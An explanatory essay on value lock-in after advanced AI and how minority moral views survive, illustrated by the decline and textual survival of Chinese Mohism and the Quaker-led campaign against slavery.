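# Value lock-in and the survival of rare value systems after advanced AI concentrates resources

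## What value lock-in is and why rare values matter to it

Value lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the set of values that powerful actors could ever come to hold. Philosophers and AI researchers who study the long-run future discuss it mostly in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. AGI could concentrate power, meaning that far fewer actors would decide what happens to most resources. It could also let those actors keep their values in force for far longer than any past ruler did, for example by having AI systems enforce a constitution.

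A value system is a set of views about what is good or right that people hold firmly enough to guide how they use resources. Value systems with few adherents have sometimes mattered a great deal. Opposition to slavery was once a minority position almost everywhere, and if values had been locked in before it spread, slavery might never have ended. A minority today may likewise hold a moral view that most people would accept after enough thought, but the people who come to control AGI may never encounter it or never adopt it.

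### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at some time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. Before the event, these actors might end up adopting many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value outside it. To count, the lock-in must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is, but it need not be permanent.

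The probabilities in this definition are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and for whom only things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people remain random. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose options count, which is hard when the entities in charge may be AI systems with a built-in aversion to certain changes. They acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in a first guess from a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

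The definition also covers only powerful actors. A moral view could survive for a million years among people without power and still fall outside the locked-in set. But if some powerful actors held the view when lock-in happened, lock-in might preserve it.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he uses it to mean an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts about as long as civilisation does, and predictably changes how good the future is. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, but a central case for him is a ruler who could change course on any day and never does. The effect on everyone else is the same as if the ruler were unable to change. MacAskill objects mainly to the word. He calls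 the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, and because that definition is based on probabilities, it does include the ruler who never changes.

MacAskill developed his three conditions to answer the common objection that the effects of anything done now, short of preventing extinction, will fade over long periods. Much of the constant change in history came from rulers dying, children not inheriting their parents' values, foreign rivals and new technology, and each of these could weaken or stop. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but certain to stop with the ball in one slot. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement not based on a model, so it is weaker than the argument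 about the causes of change.

The question is pressing because AGI may arrive while today's leaders are still in office or soon after. When MacAskill wrote, in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. In November 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought commented on a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He argued that recent shifts towards earlier dates are also reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities improve very fast. MacAskill argues that in such a period a small lead for one country or coalition could soon become a decisive one. Power over a short period can then be used to secure power over a longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those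 to secure forty. If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and a minority that wants to make the case for its values may have less time than the forecasts for AGI suggest.

### Rare value systems and important insights

A value system is rare if few people hold it, or if the people who hold it control few resources. A view that a tenth of humanity shares becomes rare in the second sense if that tenth ends up with a thousandth of the world's wealth, even if nobody changes their mind. Ordinary economics could cause this. As Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out, people's holdings of capital are far more unequal than their capacity to work, so automating labour might concentrate wealth among the owners of capital.

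Most views with very few holders are presumably mistaken, and some are dangerous, but they matter as a class because a few may contain an important insight. Such an insight is a moral claim that is correct, or that many would accept after careful reflection, but that most powerful actors do not yet hold. Reflection here means revising one's values through argument, evidence and real or imagined experience, possibly with AI help. The same Forethought piece gives a hypothetical case in which most value systems centre on consciousness, but there is some quite different kind of good that their holders would want to pursue if they knew of it.

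The definition includes an "or" because philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts. If there are, as moral realists believe, an insight is a true moral claim that the powerful have missed, and it stays true however few people accept it. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warn that the correct moral view might then strike most people as weird or even alien. Some people would learn it and not act on it, and others might prefer not to learn it because they suspect they would have to give something up.

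If there are no moral facts, a "correct" moral view has to mean something else. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests reading it as the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection. A view would then be correct relative to a person, and how many people it is correct for would depend on their starting points and how they choose to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such processes would all end in the same place. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. So an advocate of a rare view would have to show listeners that it follows from things they already care about, and for some listeners it will not. If moral facts do exist, the hard part may instead be getting people to act on a truth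 they dislike.

### Why one missing insight could cost so much

This matters mainly if a rich and peaceful future can still fall far short of the best we could achieve. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that it can, and that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. The paper defines the "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. The paper defines these quantities by comparing gambles. For example, a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 chance of eutopia or near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain.

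A toy model shows how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. It treats that value as the product of several independent factors, each scored at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is 0.5 but the average product is only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others reaches 0.034, and even one at the 99.9th percentile reaches only 0.48. A civilisation that scores 0.95 on four factors but 0.05 on the fifth, because nobody in power ever understood why the fifth mattered, has a value of about 0.04. Averaging its scores instead would give 0.77. The argument therefore depends mostly on multiplying the factors, which Moorhouse and MacAskill support mainly by analogy with a person whose life goes well in every respect except severe depression or chronic pain. That life may be nearer to the median than to the best ones.

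The moral status of digital minds is their clearest example. A future society might contain far more digital minds than humans. If people own these minds as they own software today, the minds could be much worse off than they might have been, even if none suffers. Owning a being with moral status might also be wrong in itself, and switching one off might be a death. The opposite mistake is also possible. If digital minds had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon hold most of the votes, and on moral views that put special weight on human values, almost everything worthwhile could be lost.

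Past moral progress often depended on victims of discrimination or cruelty protesting, going on strike and building movements. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a developer could design digital minds never to complain, so they may never exert this pressure. The people who first see the problem will have to raise it on their behalf, and they are likely to be a small group.

The main reason to doubt the whole claim is a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism". In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion happy people are free to live almost as they like, war is over, nature is restored, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Many would say that this future already has most of the value of the best possible one. If so, further insights are worth having, but losing them would not be a disaster.

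Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the easygoing view is surprisingly hard to turn into a consistent theory. Value would need an upper limit low enough for humanity to approach it. The limit would have to apply to what humanity adds to the universe, because the universe as a whole may contain so many other civilisations that a limit on its total value would make no practical difference to humanity's small share. The theory would also have to subtract bad things from good ones before applying the limit. If it limited each separately, one star system's worth of bads, scattered across a civilisation that fills every star system within reach, would be enough to spoil the result. But subtracting first has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of good things and a million of bad ones cancel out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would lift the total from no better than extinction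 to mostly great.

This reply shows that the easygoing view is hard to systematise, but not that it is false. Proponents of the alternative openly acknowledge that it too has an awkward implication, which is that one should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has some reason to think rare insights are less valuable than *No Easy Eutopia* implies. A future worth only a hundred-thousandth as much as the best feasible one also need not be barren or hollow, as a contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* pointed out.

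### Linear and quickly satisfied preferences

Much of the disagreement turns on how value grows with resources, and the same question decides how much room the powerful leave for anybody else. Preferences are linear if twice the resources are always worth twice as much. They are quickly satisfied if a small share of the available resources meets them almost fully. For example:

- Linear: one galaxy is worth 1 unit, and 1,000 galaxies are worth 1,000 units.
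- Quickly satisfied: one galaxy is worth 99 units, and 1,000 galaxies are worth 100 units.

An owner whose preferences are quickly satisfied could give up 999 of those galaxies and lose a hundredth of what she values, while an owner with linear preferences would lose nearly everything. A minority that wants distant galaxies for some moral purpose can therefore get them from quickly satisfied owners by offering little in return, but has to compete with linear owners for every galaxy.

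Linear preferences need not be moral. Someone might want as many happy copies of himself as possible, or more and more shrines to his own image. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that people who are rich enough will soon satisfy their other wants, so any linear preferences they have will determine most of their spending, though it notes great uncertainty about what people's preferences will be. Wealth by itself also doesn't turn people towards moral goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's billionaire wealth at around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

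### Four ways a rare view can still count

People who hold a rare view can keep resources of their own, persuade others, or trade. If none of these works, someone can record the view for later people to take up.

Keeping resources requires the least from everyone else. The holders of rare values need to own something when the distribution of resources becomes fixed, and they need protection against seizure, which might come from law or from a technology that makes territory much easier to hold than to take. But if their insight is about how to use resources well, and value is linear in resources, a group with a thousandth of the resources secures only about a thousandth of the value by its own efforts.

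Persuasion has no such limit, because a convinced majority brings its own resources, but it does require people willing to listen. *The value of moral diversity* describes powerful "champions" of rare value systems who could use AI systems to develop the strongest version of their view and then argue for it among their equals. People without power could do the same in principle, but they might lack access to the AI labour, depend on the goodwill of those they want to convince, or not get a hearing. Even champions may fail to persuade their equals. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and rulers might use superintelligent advisers in the same way.

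Moral trade is an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better by its own moral standards, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and in return Annie stops dropping litter. For a minority to trade this way, it must have something to offer, and the two sides must care about different things.

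A written record can outlast everyone who believed it. Finnveden and colleagues observe that people who could write, such as the Bible's writers, have more influence on today's world than anyone who lived before writing. But a text preserves only part of a view. Those writers did not write down enough for us to know what they would have said about a dilemma created by a new technology. A text also depends on a later reader who has some power and is still looking for moral ideas, and there may be no such reader. Finnveden and colleagues list halting all progress in philosophy as one way an institution could keep its values from drifting.

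## Mohism in early imperial China: texts that outlived their followers

The Mohists were the followers of Mo Di, known as Mozi ("Master Mo"), who taught in China in the late fifth century BCE. For about two hundred years, they and the Confucians were China's two leading moral schools. Then the Mohists disappeared, and hardly anyone read their writings for most of the next two thousand years. But a copy survived, so their history shows how far a written record can preserve a moral view that has lost its followers.

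### Inclusive care and the argument for it

Mozi lived early in the Warring States period (479–221 BCE), when large states were conquering smaller ones. His followers taught *jian ai*, the doctrine that people should have as much concern for others' lives, families and states as for their own, and should try to benefit those they deal with. Translators have called it "universal love" or "impartial love", but Chris Fraser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, prefers "inclusive care" because the Chinese term usually means a dispassionate concern for people's welfare.

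The Mohists argued for impartial care mainly from its consequences. They said that war, robbery and feuds happen because people exclude others from their concern, and that if rulers cared about other states as they care about their own, none of them would attack. When opponents called the doctrine unworkable, the Mohists replied that anyone who had to leave his family in another person's care would choose someone who practised it. They also argued that a good son should practise it because people tend to return good treatment, so caring for other people's parents is a good way to get them to care for his.

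Fraser points out that the Mohists compared inclusive care only with complete disregard for others. This argument shows that everyone deserves some concern, but not that everyone deserves equal concern. In practice, the Mohists asked for less than their slogan suggests. They asked people to do no harm, help neighbours in need, and look after those who have no family. Later Mohists held that care has no degrees but that its practice begins with those closest to us.

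The Mohists also saw that a custom can be old and universal and still be wrong. They described a country whose people supposedly ate their first-born sons and thought it proper, and reasoned that the Chinese could be just as mistaken about their own customs. They proposed to judge every practice by whether it benefited everyone, and counted wealth, a large population and social order as benefits. Fraser considers this the world's earliest form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge right and wrong by results. He notes that philosophers still take the general approach seriously. Inclusive care and the criticism of custom are therefore both good candidates for important insights, even if the Mohists' own versions were flawed.

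### A disciplined movement

Most Mohists seem to have come from the rising classes of craftsmen, merchants and soldiers. They formed groups under grand masters, who trained members and found them posts in government or the army. Members paid contributions, and a group could expel those who neglected their duties. In *Mozi*, Knoblock and Riegel (2013) retell a tradition that Mozi's chief disciple, Qin Guli, worked so hard in his first three years of service that even Mozi pitied him.

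The Mohists condemned aggression but believed in self-defence, and some became experts in siege warfare who hurried to help cities under attack. In one story, Mozi talks the ruler of the powerful state of Chu out of attacking the small state of Song. When it rains on his way home, a gatekeeper in Song refuses to let him in.

At their peak, in the fourth and third centuries BCE, the Mohists had as much influence as any other school. The Confucian philosopher Mencius complained that the words of Mozi and another rival, Yang Zhu, filled the world. But Mohism never became an orthodoxy. Its followers advised rulers, fought for them, and depended on them to put Mohist ideas into practice.

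### The Qin and Han empires

In 221 BCE the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals, and its king became China's First Emperor. In 213 BCE his minister Li Si ordered officials to burn the books of the other schools. Li Si had studied under the Confucian Xunzi, and Fraser thinks Mohist political theory, which called for a centralised state and a single moral standard, probably influenced both men.

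The Qin dynasty fell in 207 BCE, and the Han dynasty followed. Confucianism won the favour of the Han court in 136 BCE, and Confucius gradually became China's most revered sage. The Mohist movement had vanished by the middle of the Western Han (206 BCE–24 CE), around 100 BCE.

### Why the school disappeared

The Qin book burning can't by itself explain why Confucianism recovered and Mohism did not, because the same campaign targeted the Confucians, who had the emperor's support within a century. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese culture, gives a version of the view that the state destroyed Mohism, citing the book burning and a Han ban on knights-errant. The Mohists were organised and sometimes armed, which might well have worried a new empire, and Knoblock and Riegel can imagine Qin censors singling them out. But Knoblock and Riegel also call it a "common but questionable assumption"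 that the Qin suppressed the schools in general.

The Han court's choice of Confucianism explains the timing of the Mohists' decline only a little better. Pines writes in the encyclopedia entry *Mohism* that the Mohists were largely absent from intellectual life from the second century BCE onward, so their decline was probably well under way when the court made its choice in 136 BCE. Official favour for their rivals may have done more to prevent a recovery than to cause the decline.

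The sinologist A. C. Graham suggested instead that the Mohists lost their clients when unification eliminated the small states that had needed their skill in defending cities. Unification also left only one court to persuade, so an adviser it turned away had no other ruler to approach. Mozi had travelled from state to state looking for a ruler who would employ him, and his followers had chosen which doctrine to present first according to the problems of the state they were visiting.

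Fraser agrees with Graham about the lost market but gives more weight to the fact that other schools had taken over the more attractive Mohist ideas by the middle of the Western Han. A late passage in the book of Xunzi, who had attacked Mohist economics, recommends "comprehensive benefit and inclusive care". Gongsun Hong, a Confucian who became chancellor under the Han, explained benevolence in plainly Mohist terms, as caring inclusively and impartially. Mohist ideas about promoting officials on merit also helped shape Qin and Han policy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)*.

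Most of what remained distinctively Mohist was unattractive. The Mohists wanted plain burials and no musical entertainments, and many wore rough clothes and worked day and night. A hostile account in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, describes them driving each other on until they had no flesh left on their calves. Apart from Mencius, ancient critics mostly objected to this way of life and said little against inclusive care. Mohist ethics was probably easier to absorb as a result, because people who liked it could adopt a version of it without giving up music.

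Pines adds that the Mohists quarrelled and split, and that they turned from politics to abstract questions of logic and knowledge. Rulers may have stopped listening to them because of this turn. The quarrels are a weaker explanation for Mohism's decline, since Confucians also attacked each other and their school survived. Xunzi, for example, criticised Mencius harshly.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Mohism declined because of absorption and an unappealing way of life, and that the loss of military work sped up the decline. The evidence counts fairly strongly against suppression as the main cause. It is much weaker on how much each of the other causes contributed, because Han sources mention Mozi only briefly and historians have to infer why people stopped joining.

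The Albigensian Crusade is a more violent case. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, cites it as an example of a value system entrenching itself by destroying a competitor. Pope Innocent III launched the crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By MacAskill's account, it killed about 200,000 Cathars between 1209 and 1229, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Historians R. I. Moore and Mark Gregory Pegg argue that there was no organised Cathar church, and that inquisitors and later scholars constructed one out of scattered local dissent. Others, including Peter Biller, defend the older view that it existed. The persecution was real in either case, but if Moore and Pegg are right, it is hard to say how many of the dead were Cathars. The crusaders certainly killed many Catholics too. The Mohists seem to have disappeared without such an enemy,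 perhaps simply because too few people wanted to join them.

### How the *Mozi* survived

Early Chinese texts circulated as separate bundles of bamboo strips. Knoblock and Riegel credit the Han court bibliographer Liu Xiang (79–6 BCE) with collecting the Mohist ones into a book, the *Mozi*. Carine Defoort, a sinologist at Leuven, is more cautious, noting in *古代的墨學,現代的建構* ("Ancient Mohism, Modern Construction") that only two brief pieces of ancient evidence support Liu Xiang's role. If he did compile it, the book took shape after the last Mohist groups had disappeared.

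The *Mozi* originally had 71 chapters, of which 53 survive. The figures below come from Fraser's supplementary article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Texts and Authorship*. Defoort and Pines give the same totals.

| Part of the *Mozi* | Original chapters | Surviving chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Short essays and anecdotes | 7 | 7 |
| Essays on the main doctrines, and criticism of the Confucians | 32 | 24 |
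| Logic, language and science | 6 | 6 |
| Dialogues and stories about Mozi | 5 | 5 |
| Defence of cities | 21 | 11 |
| Total | 71 | 53 |

All three essays on inclusive care and all three against aggression survive, largely by luck. Fraser writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Textual History and Philological Issues* that an abridged edition became so popular in the seventh century that most of the full text dropped out of Chinese literature for nearly a thousand years. The complete surviving text lasted because someone had included it in the Daoist canon, a collection of 1,476 titles, perhaps because some Daoists had come to regard Mozi as an immortal. Boltz and Schemmel (2013), in *The Language of ‘Knowledge’ and ‘Space’ in the Later Mohist Canon*, describe the canon's 1445 printing as the nearest thing to a first edition and say that scholars know very little about the text's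 earlier history. A publisher issued the whole book again in 1552.

Copying had badly damaged the *Mozi*. The chapters on logic once contained short statements in two rows, one above the other, but a copyist read straight down the page and mixed the rows together. With no living Mohists to correct such errors, some passages became unintelligible. Digital storage could prevent this kind of damage, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone cared what the text meant.

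Meanwhile, most educated people knew Mozi through his enemies. Mencius had charged that inclusive care amounted to having no father, and from the late Western Han onwards writers repeated the charge as a stock phrase, often to attack someone else. The Tang-dynasty essayist Han Yu (768–824) used it against Buddhism and Daoism. He also wrote a short piece praising Mozi, but Defoort sees no clear sign that he had read the *Mozi*. A few later Confucians objected to the charge. Li Zhi (1527–1602) asked how a man could be said to have no father if, by loving other people's fathers, he led everyone to love his own.

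### The Qing revival

Serious recovery of the text began under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). The official Bi Yuan, with the help of other scholars, spent more than a year correcting it and wrote the preface to his edition in 1783. Wang Zhong, a member of his circle, had written his own preface in 1780, in which he accused Mencius of slandering Mozi. Defending Mozi could still damage a scholar's reputation, nearly two thousand years after his school had vanished. The scholar Weng Fanggang called Wang a criminal against Confucian moral teaching and mocked him as "the Mohist Wang Zhong". When Wang's son republished the preface in 1818, he removed the accusation against Mencius.

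Di (2025), in *The Rediscovery of Mozi in Early Modern East Asia*, finds similar interest outside China in the eighteenth century, including in the work of the Korean scholar Hong Daeyong. But Sun Yirang's edition did the most to restore Mozi's standing. Sun spent half his life on the text, finishing a first version in 1893 and a second in 1894, and restored Wang Zhong's original words. The reformer Liang Qichao, who received a copy as a young man, later recalled that it had changed his view of the ancient philosophers.

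The Mohism that was revived was partly its editors' reconstruction. Modern introductions usually present it as a system of ten doctrines, but Defoort found no one before the late eighteenth century who described it that way. The main evidence is a passage in which Mozi lists what to teach in different kinds of state, and the copy in the Daoist canon names only nine doctrines there. In 1832 Wang Niansun restored two missing characters, which added the condemnation of aggression, and Sun then presented the ten as the core of Mohist thought. Defoort accepts that some ancient Mohists may have seen their teaching this way, but she argues that later readers had to choose a framework for it and could have chosen many others.

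These readers also had their own purposes. China was in a deep national crisis in the nineteenth century, and scholars who had encountered Western science and logic looked for equivalents in their own past. Much of the excitement was therefore about the chapters on logic. Inclusive care still had opponents, including the writer Guo Moruo, who in 1943 called Mozi's thought thoroughly reactionary and his love impartial only in name. Members of the Chinese army have been active in a modern association for Mozi studies, which Knoblock and Riegel read as a sign of interest in the Mohist case for strong national defence.

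The Mohists' arguments survived in writing for some two thousand years, but for nearly all of that time the complete doctrine guided no government or movement. The parts that did affect policy were those that Confucians and officials had adopted while there were still Mohists to argue with. Educated Chinese did not take up the rest until they lost confidence in the tradition that had replaced Mohism. Rulers who could prevent such a loss of confidence might keep a perfect copy of the *Mozi* forever and never have a reason to read it.

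## Quaker opposition to slavery: a minority that changed the majority

The Quakers, or Society of Friends, are a Protestant group that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century. They are pacifists, and they had no priesthood or fixed creed. In 1688 four of them in Pennsylvania protested against slavery, which almost everyone else accepted, including most Quakers. By 1838 Britain had ended slavery in most of its empire, and today no country permits it by law. While the Mohists' doctrine survived for most of two thousand years in a book that hardly anyone read, the Quakers who opposed slavery won over a majority in about a century, even though Quakers remained a tiny part of the population.

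### How the Quakers persuaded each other

The four men lived in Germantown, now part of Philadelphia, and signed their petition on 18 April 1688. According to the National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, it was the first protest against African American slavery by a religious body in the English colonies. The signers appealed to the Golden Rule and asked whether anyone would want to be sold or enslaved for life. In the text transcribed in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, they point out that European sailors dreaded capture by Turkish slavers, and that people who called themselves Christians were doing something worse. Their local meeting passed the petition to the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia. According to ExplorePAHistory, the quarterly meeting called it "a thing of too great a weight for this meeting to determine" and passed it on to the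 yearly meeting, the highest Quaker body in the region, which did not decide the matter either.

Many Quaker slaveholders were influential. In the 1730s more than half the members of the Philadelphia Monthly Meeting owned slaves, according to the video series QuakerSpeak, and wealthy elders were the chief opponents of Benjamin Lay (1681–1759), an English Quaker who had seen plantation slavery in Barbados. Lay called all slave-keepers apostates and accused individual Quakers by name in a book that his friend Benjamin Franklin printed in 1737. He had not obtained the required approval from a Quaker committee, the Overseers of the Press, and the yearly meeting took out newspaper advertisements to dissociate itself from him, according to Quakers in the World's *Benjamin Lay*.

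On 19 September 1738, Lay walked into the yearly meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, with a military uniform and a sword under his coat. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* describes how he carried a hollowed-out book with a bladder of red juice inside. When he ran his sword through the book, the juice spattered the people near him like blood. The yearly meeting formally disowned him that year and claimed that he had never truly been a Quaker, according to Tri-College Libraries' *Benjamin Lay*.

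John Woolman and Anthony Benezet were more tactful and had more success. Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, published an essay against slaveholding in 1754 with the Quaker overseers' approval, and he visited slave owners at home to reason with them. Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, wrote pamphlets and mailed them throughout the colonies and England. In 1758 the yearly meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and it appointed Woolman and others to visit members who owned slaves. In 1776, 88 years after the Germantown petition, it told local meetings to disown anyone who refused to free their slaves.

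Columbia historian Christopher Leslie Brown offered an explanation on the 80,000 Hours podcast for why the Quakers turned against slavery when other churches did not. He pointed out that any Quaker could speak on religious matters. Because Quakers had no official theology, the majority could not dismiss a critic of slavery as a heretic. They could expel a disruptive critic like Lay, but others kept making his argument. By the mid-eighteenth century, many Quakers also feared that they had become less devout than their grandparents. Quakers were supposed to distrust wealth and reject violence. Slavery made people rich and depended on violence, so giving it up was a way to show that they were still a people apart.

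But open discussion wasn't enough in Barbados, where there were many Quakers in the late seventeenth century. A few objected to slaveholding, but others quickly silenced them, and no antislavery tradition developed. Barbados was a sugar colony whose whole economy rested on slavery. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, enslaved people typically made up 5% or 10% of the population, and free people of modest means did the same kinds of work, so a Pennsylvania Quaker could give up his slaves without overturning his society. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that even people with unusually suitable beliefs may ignore a moral argument if accepting it meant giving up nearly everything.

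### From a Quaker rule to an act of Parliament

For a long time, Quakers asked only other Quakers to give up slaves. When American Quakers urged English Quakers to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the richer and better-connected ones refused, to avoid controversy.

Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this. The colonists claimed natural rights in their quarrel with Parliament, and Benezet and other Quakers asked why enslaved Africans did not have the same rights. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side proposed to free anyone, but once each had blamed the other, slavery no longer looked like an unalterable fact, and opposing it became a way to show virtue.

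British Quakers set up an antislavery committee in 1783, but it attracted little attention because of prejudice against religious dissenters. On 22 May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Gloucestershire County Council's *The Quakers* puts the number of Quakers in Britain at about 20,000, while Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery in Britain* gives 50,000. That is between 0.2% and 0.6% of a population of roughly nine million.

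The Quakers had advantages out of proportion to their numbers. James Phillips, who owned the shop, printed the committee's literature, and other members were bankers and merchants. About 150 Quaker correspondents around the country already knew and trusted each other. The committee sent out what may have been the first fundraising letters by post, and about 2,000 people in 39 counties gave money.

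The Quakers still needed allies because the oath required of members kept them out of Parliament, as Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery* explains. The Anglicans on the committee included Granville Sharp, who had received a letter from Benezet as early as 1774, and Thomas Clarkson, who rode about 35,000 miles collecting evidence. William Wilberforce, an Anglican member of Parliament, became their spokesman there.

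Within a few years petitions were reaching Parliament from all over Britain, and many people had stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Brown points out that most supporters had to give up little. A person in Nottingham who signed a petition probably owned no slaves and knew nobody who did. By his account, most people already sensed that slavery was wrong, but few had believed that someone ought to end it and been willing to spend years trying.

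Parliament acted against slavery when politics happened to shift. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, and the ministry that followed included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. That ministry lasted only about a year, but abolishing the trade was one of the few things its members agreed on, and they did so in 1807. Many campaigners expected slavery itself to decline afterwards, but it didn't, and slaveholders had powerful allies in the governments of the 1820s. Then the Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote and brought in a Parliament more open to abolitionists. In 1833 that Parliament passed an act to gradually free most enslaved people in the empire. It also gave their owners £20 million, or 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing.

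### The part played by enslaved people

Enslaved people had always resisted. They ran away, killed their captors and founded free settlements in remote country, and slaveholders punished them with maiming and death. In 1791 they began a revolution in French Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), which was then the richest slave colony in the Americas. They won their freedom, and France abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794, although Napoleon reversed this in 1802. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled at Christmas 1831. Their revolt helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery itself endangered the British colonies, and it probably hastened the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833.

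MacAskill devotes much of his account of abolition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to Lay and the Quakers. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that this account leaves out the American Civil War and Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, and gives too little weight to the money paid to slave owners. MacAskill says in the book that a full account would cover resistance by enslaved people. He concentrates on the Quakers because he wants to explain the surprising part of abolition, and it is not surprising that people resist their own enslavement.

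That is a fair reason for choosing a subject, but Schliesser's criticism still matters for anyone who wants to copy the Quakers. Persuasion ended slavery in Pennsylvania's Quaker meetings, but ending it in Haiti and the American South took war, and even in Britain a revolt and a very large payment also helped end it. The white campaigners also had blind spots that enslaved people could have corrected. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Brown says that hardly any of them asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that almost all believed in some form of racial inferiority.

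### British pressure on other states

Abolition became an international campaign after 1815, when the defeat of Napoleon left Britain the world's strongest power. Britain used treaties and bribes to persuade other governments to give up the slave trade, and its navy patrolled the West African coast. MacAskill cites an estimate that the campaign cost Britain almost 2% of its national income a year from 1807 to 1867. Results came slowly. Traders shipped more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s, and slavery remained legal in Saudi Arabia until 1962 and in Mauritania until 1980.

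Brown claims that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. Haiti is an exception, and several northern American states acted early, but he is probably right about most of the world. The campaigners had persuaded the public in one country, which happened to have the strongest navy. If they had won over the Dutch or the Danes instead, their success might have stayed local.

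A government that gives way to warships has not been persuaded by a moral argument, although its people may later come to believe in the new rule. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the similar example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Power can also spread a bad view this way. By the late nineteenth century, European states were citing the suppression of slavery as a reason to colonise Africa.

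### Could abolition have failed to happen?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that we should take seriously the idea that abolition was contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened and slavery might still be legal and widespread today. He relies heavily on Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment that followed the American Revolution, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices.

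Their case rests largely on how long slavery lasted without an organised movement against it. Roman lawyers had already called it contrary to nature, and Europeans had discussed natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans. Brown knows of no earlier movement that wanted to abolish slavery everywhere. The abolitionist movement also depended a lot on luck. If Britain had kept its American colonies, slaveholders would have had a larger lobby, and no British government would have wanted to provoke them. MacAskill also cites the historian Michael Taylor, who thinks emancipation could have stalled if it had not come by 1838, because Wilberforce and another leading campaigner had died by then.

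The best-known counterargument is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) seriously weakened the claim about profits. Slavery was still very profitable when Parliament acted, and MacAskill points out in his Next Big Idea Club summary, *What We Owe the Future*, that the price of sugar in England rose by half when slavery ended. Brown adds that he can think of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

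In Wright's (2020) more modest version of Williams's argument, abolition became possible once British industry no longer depended on slavery. Drescher's evidence doesn't refute this, because slavery could be very profitable for planters and still matter less to the country than it once had. Parliament may also have acted on a mistaken belief that the Caribbean colonies were in decline. A review of Drescher's work in The New York Review of Books criticizes him for not explaining why so many people at the time believed this.

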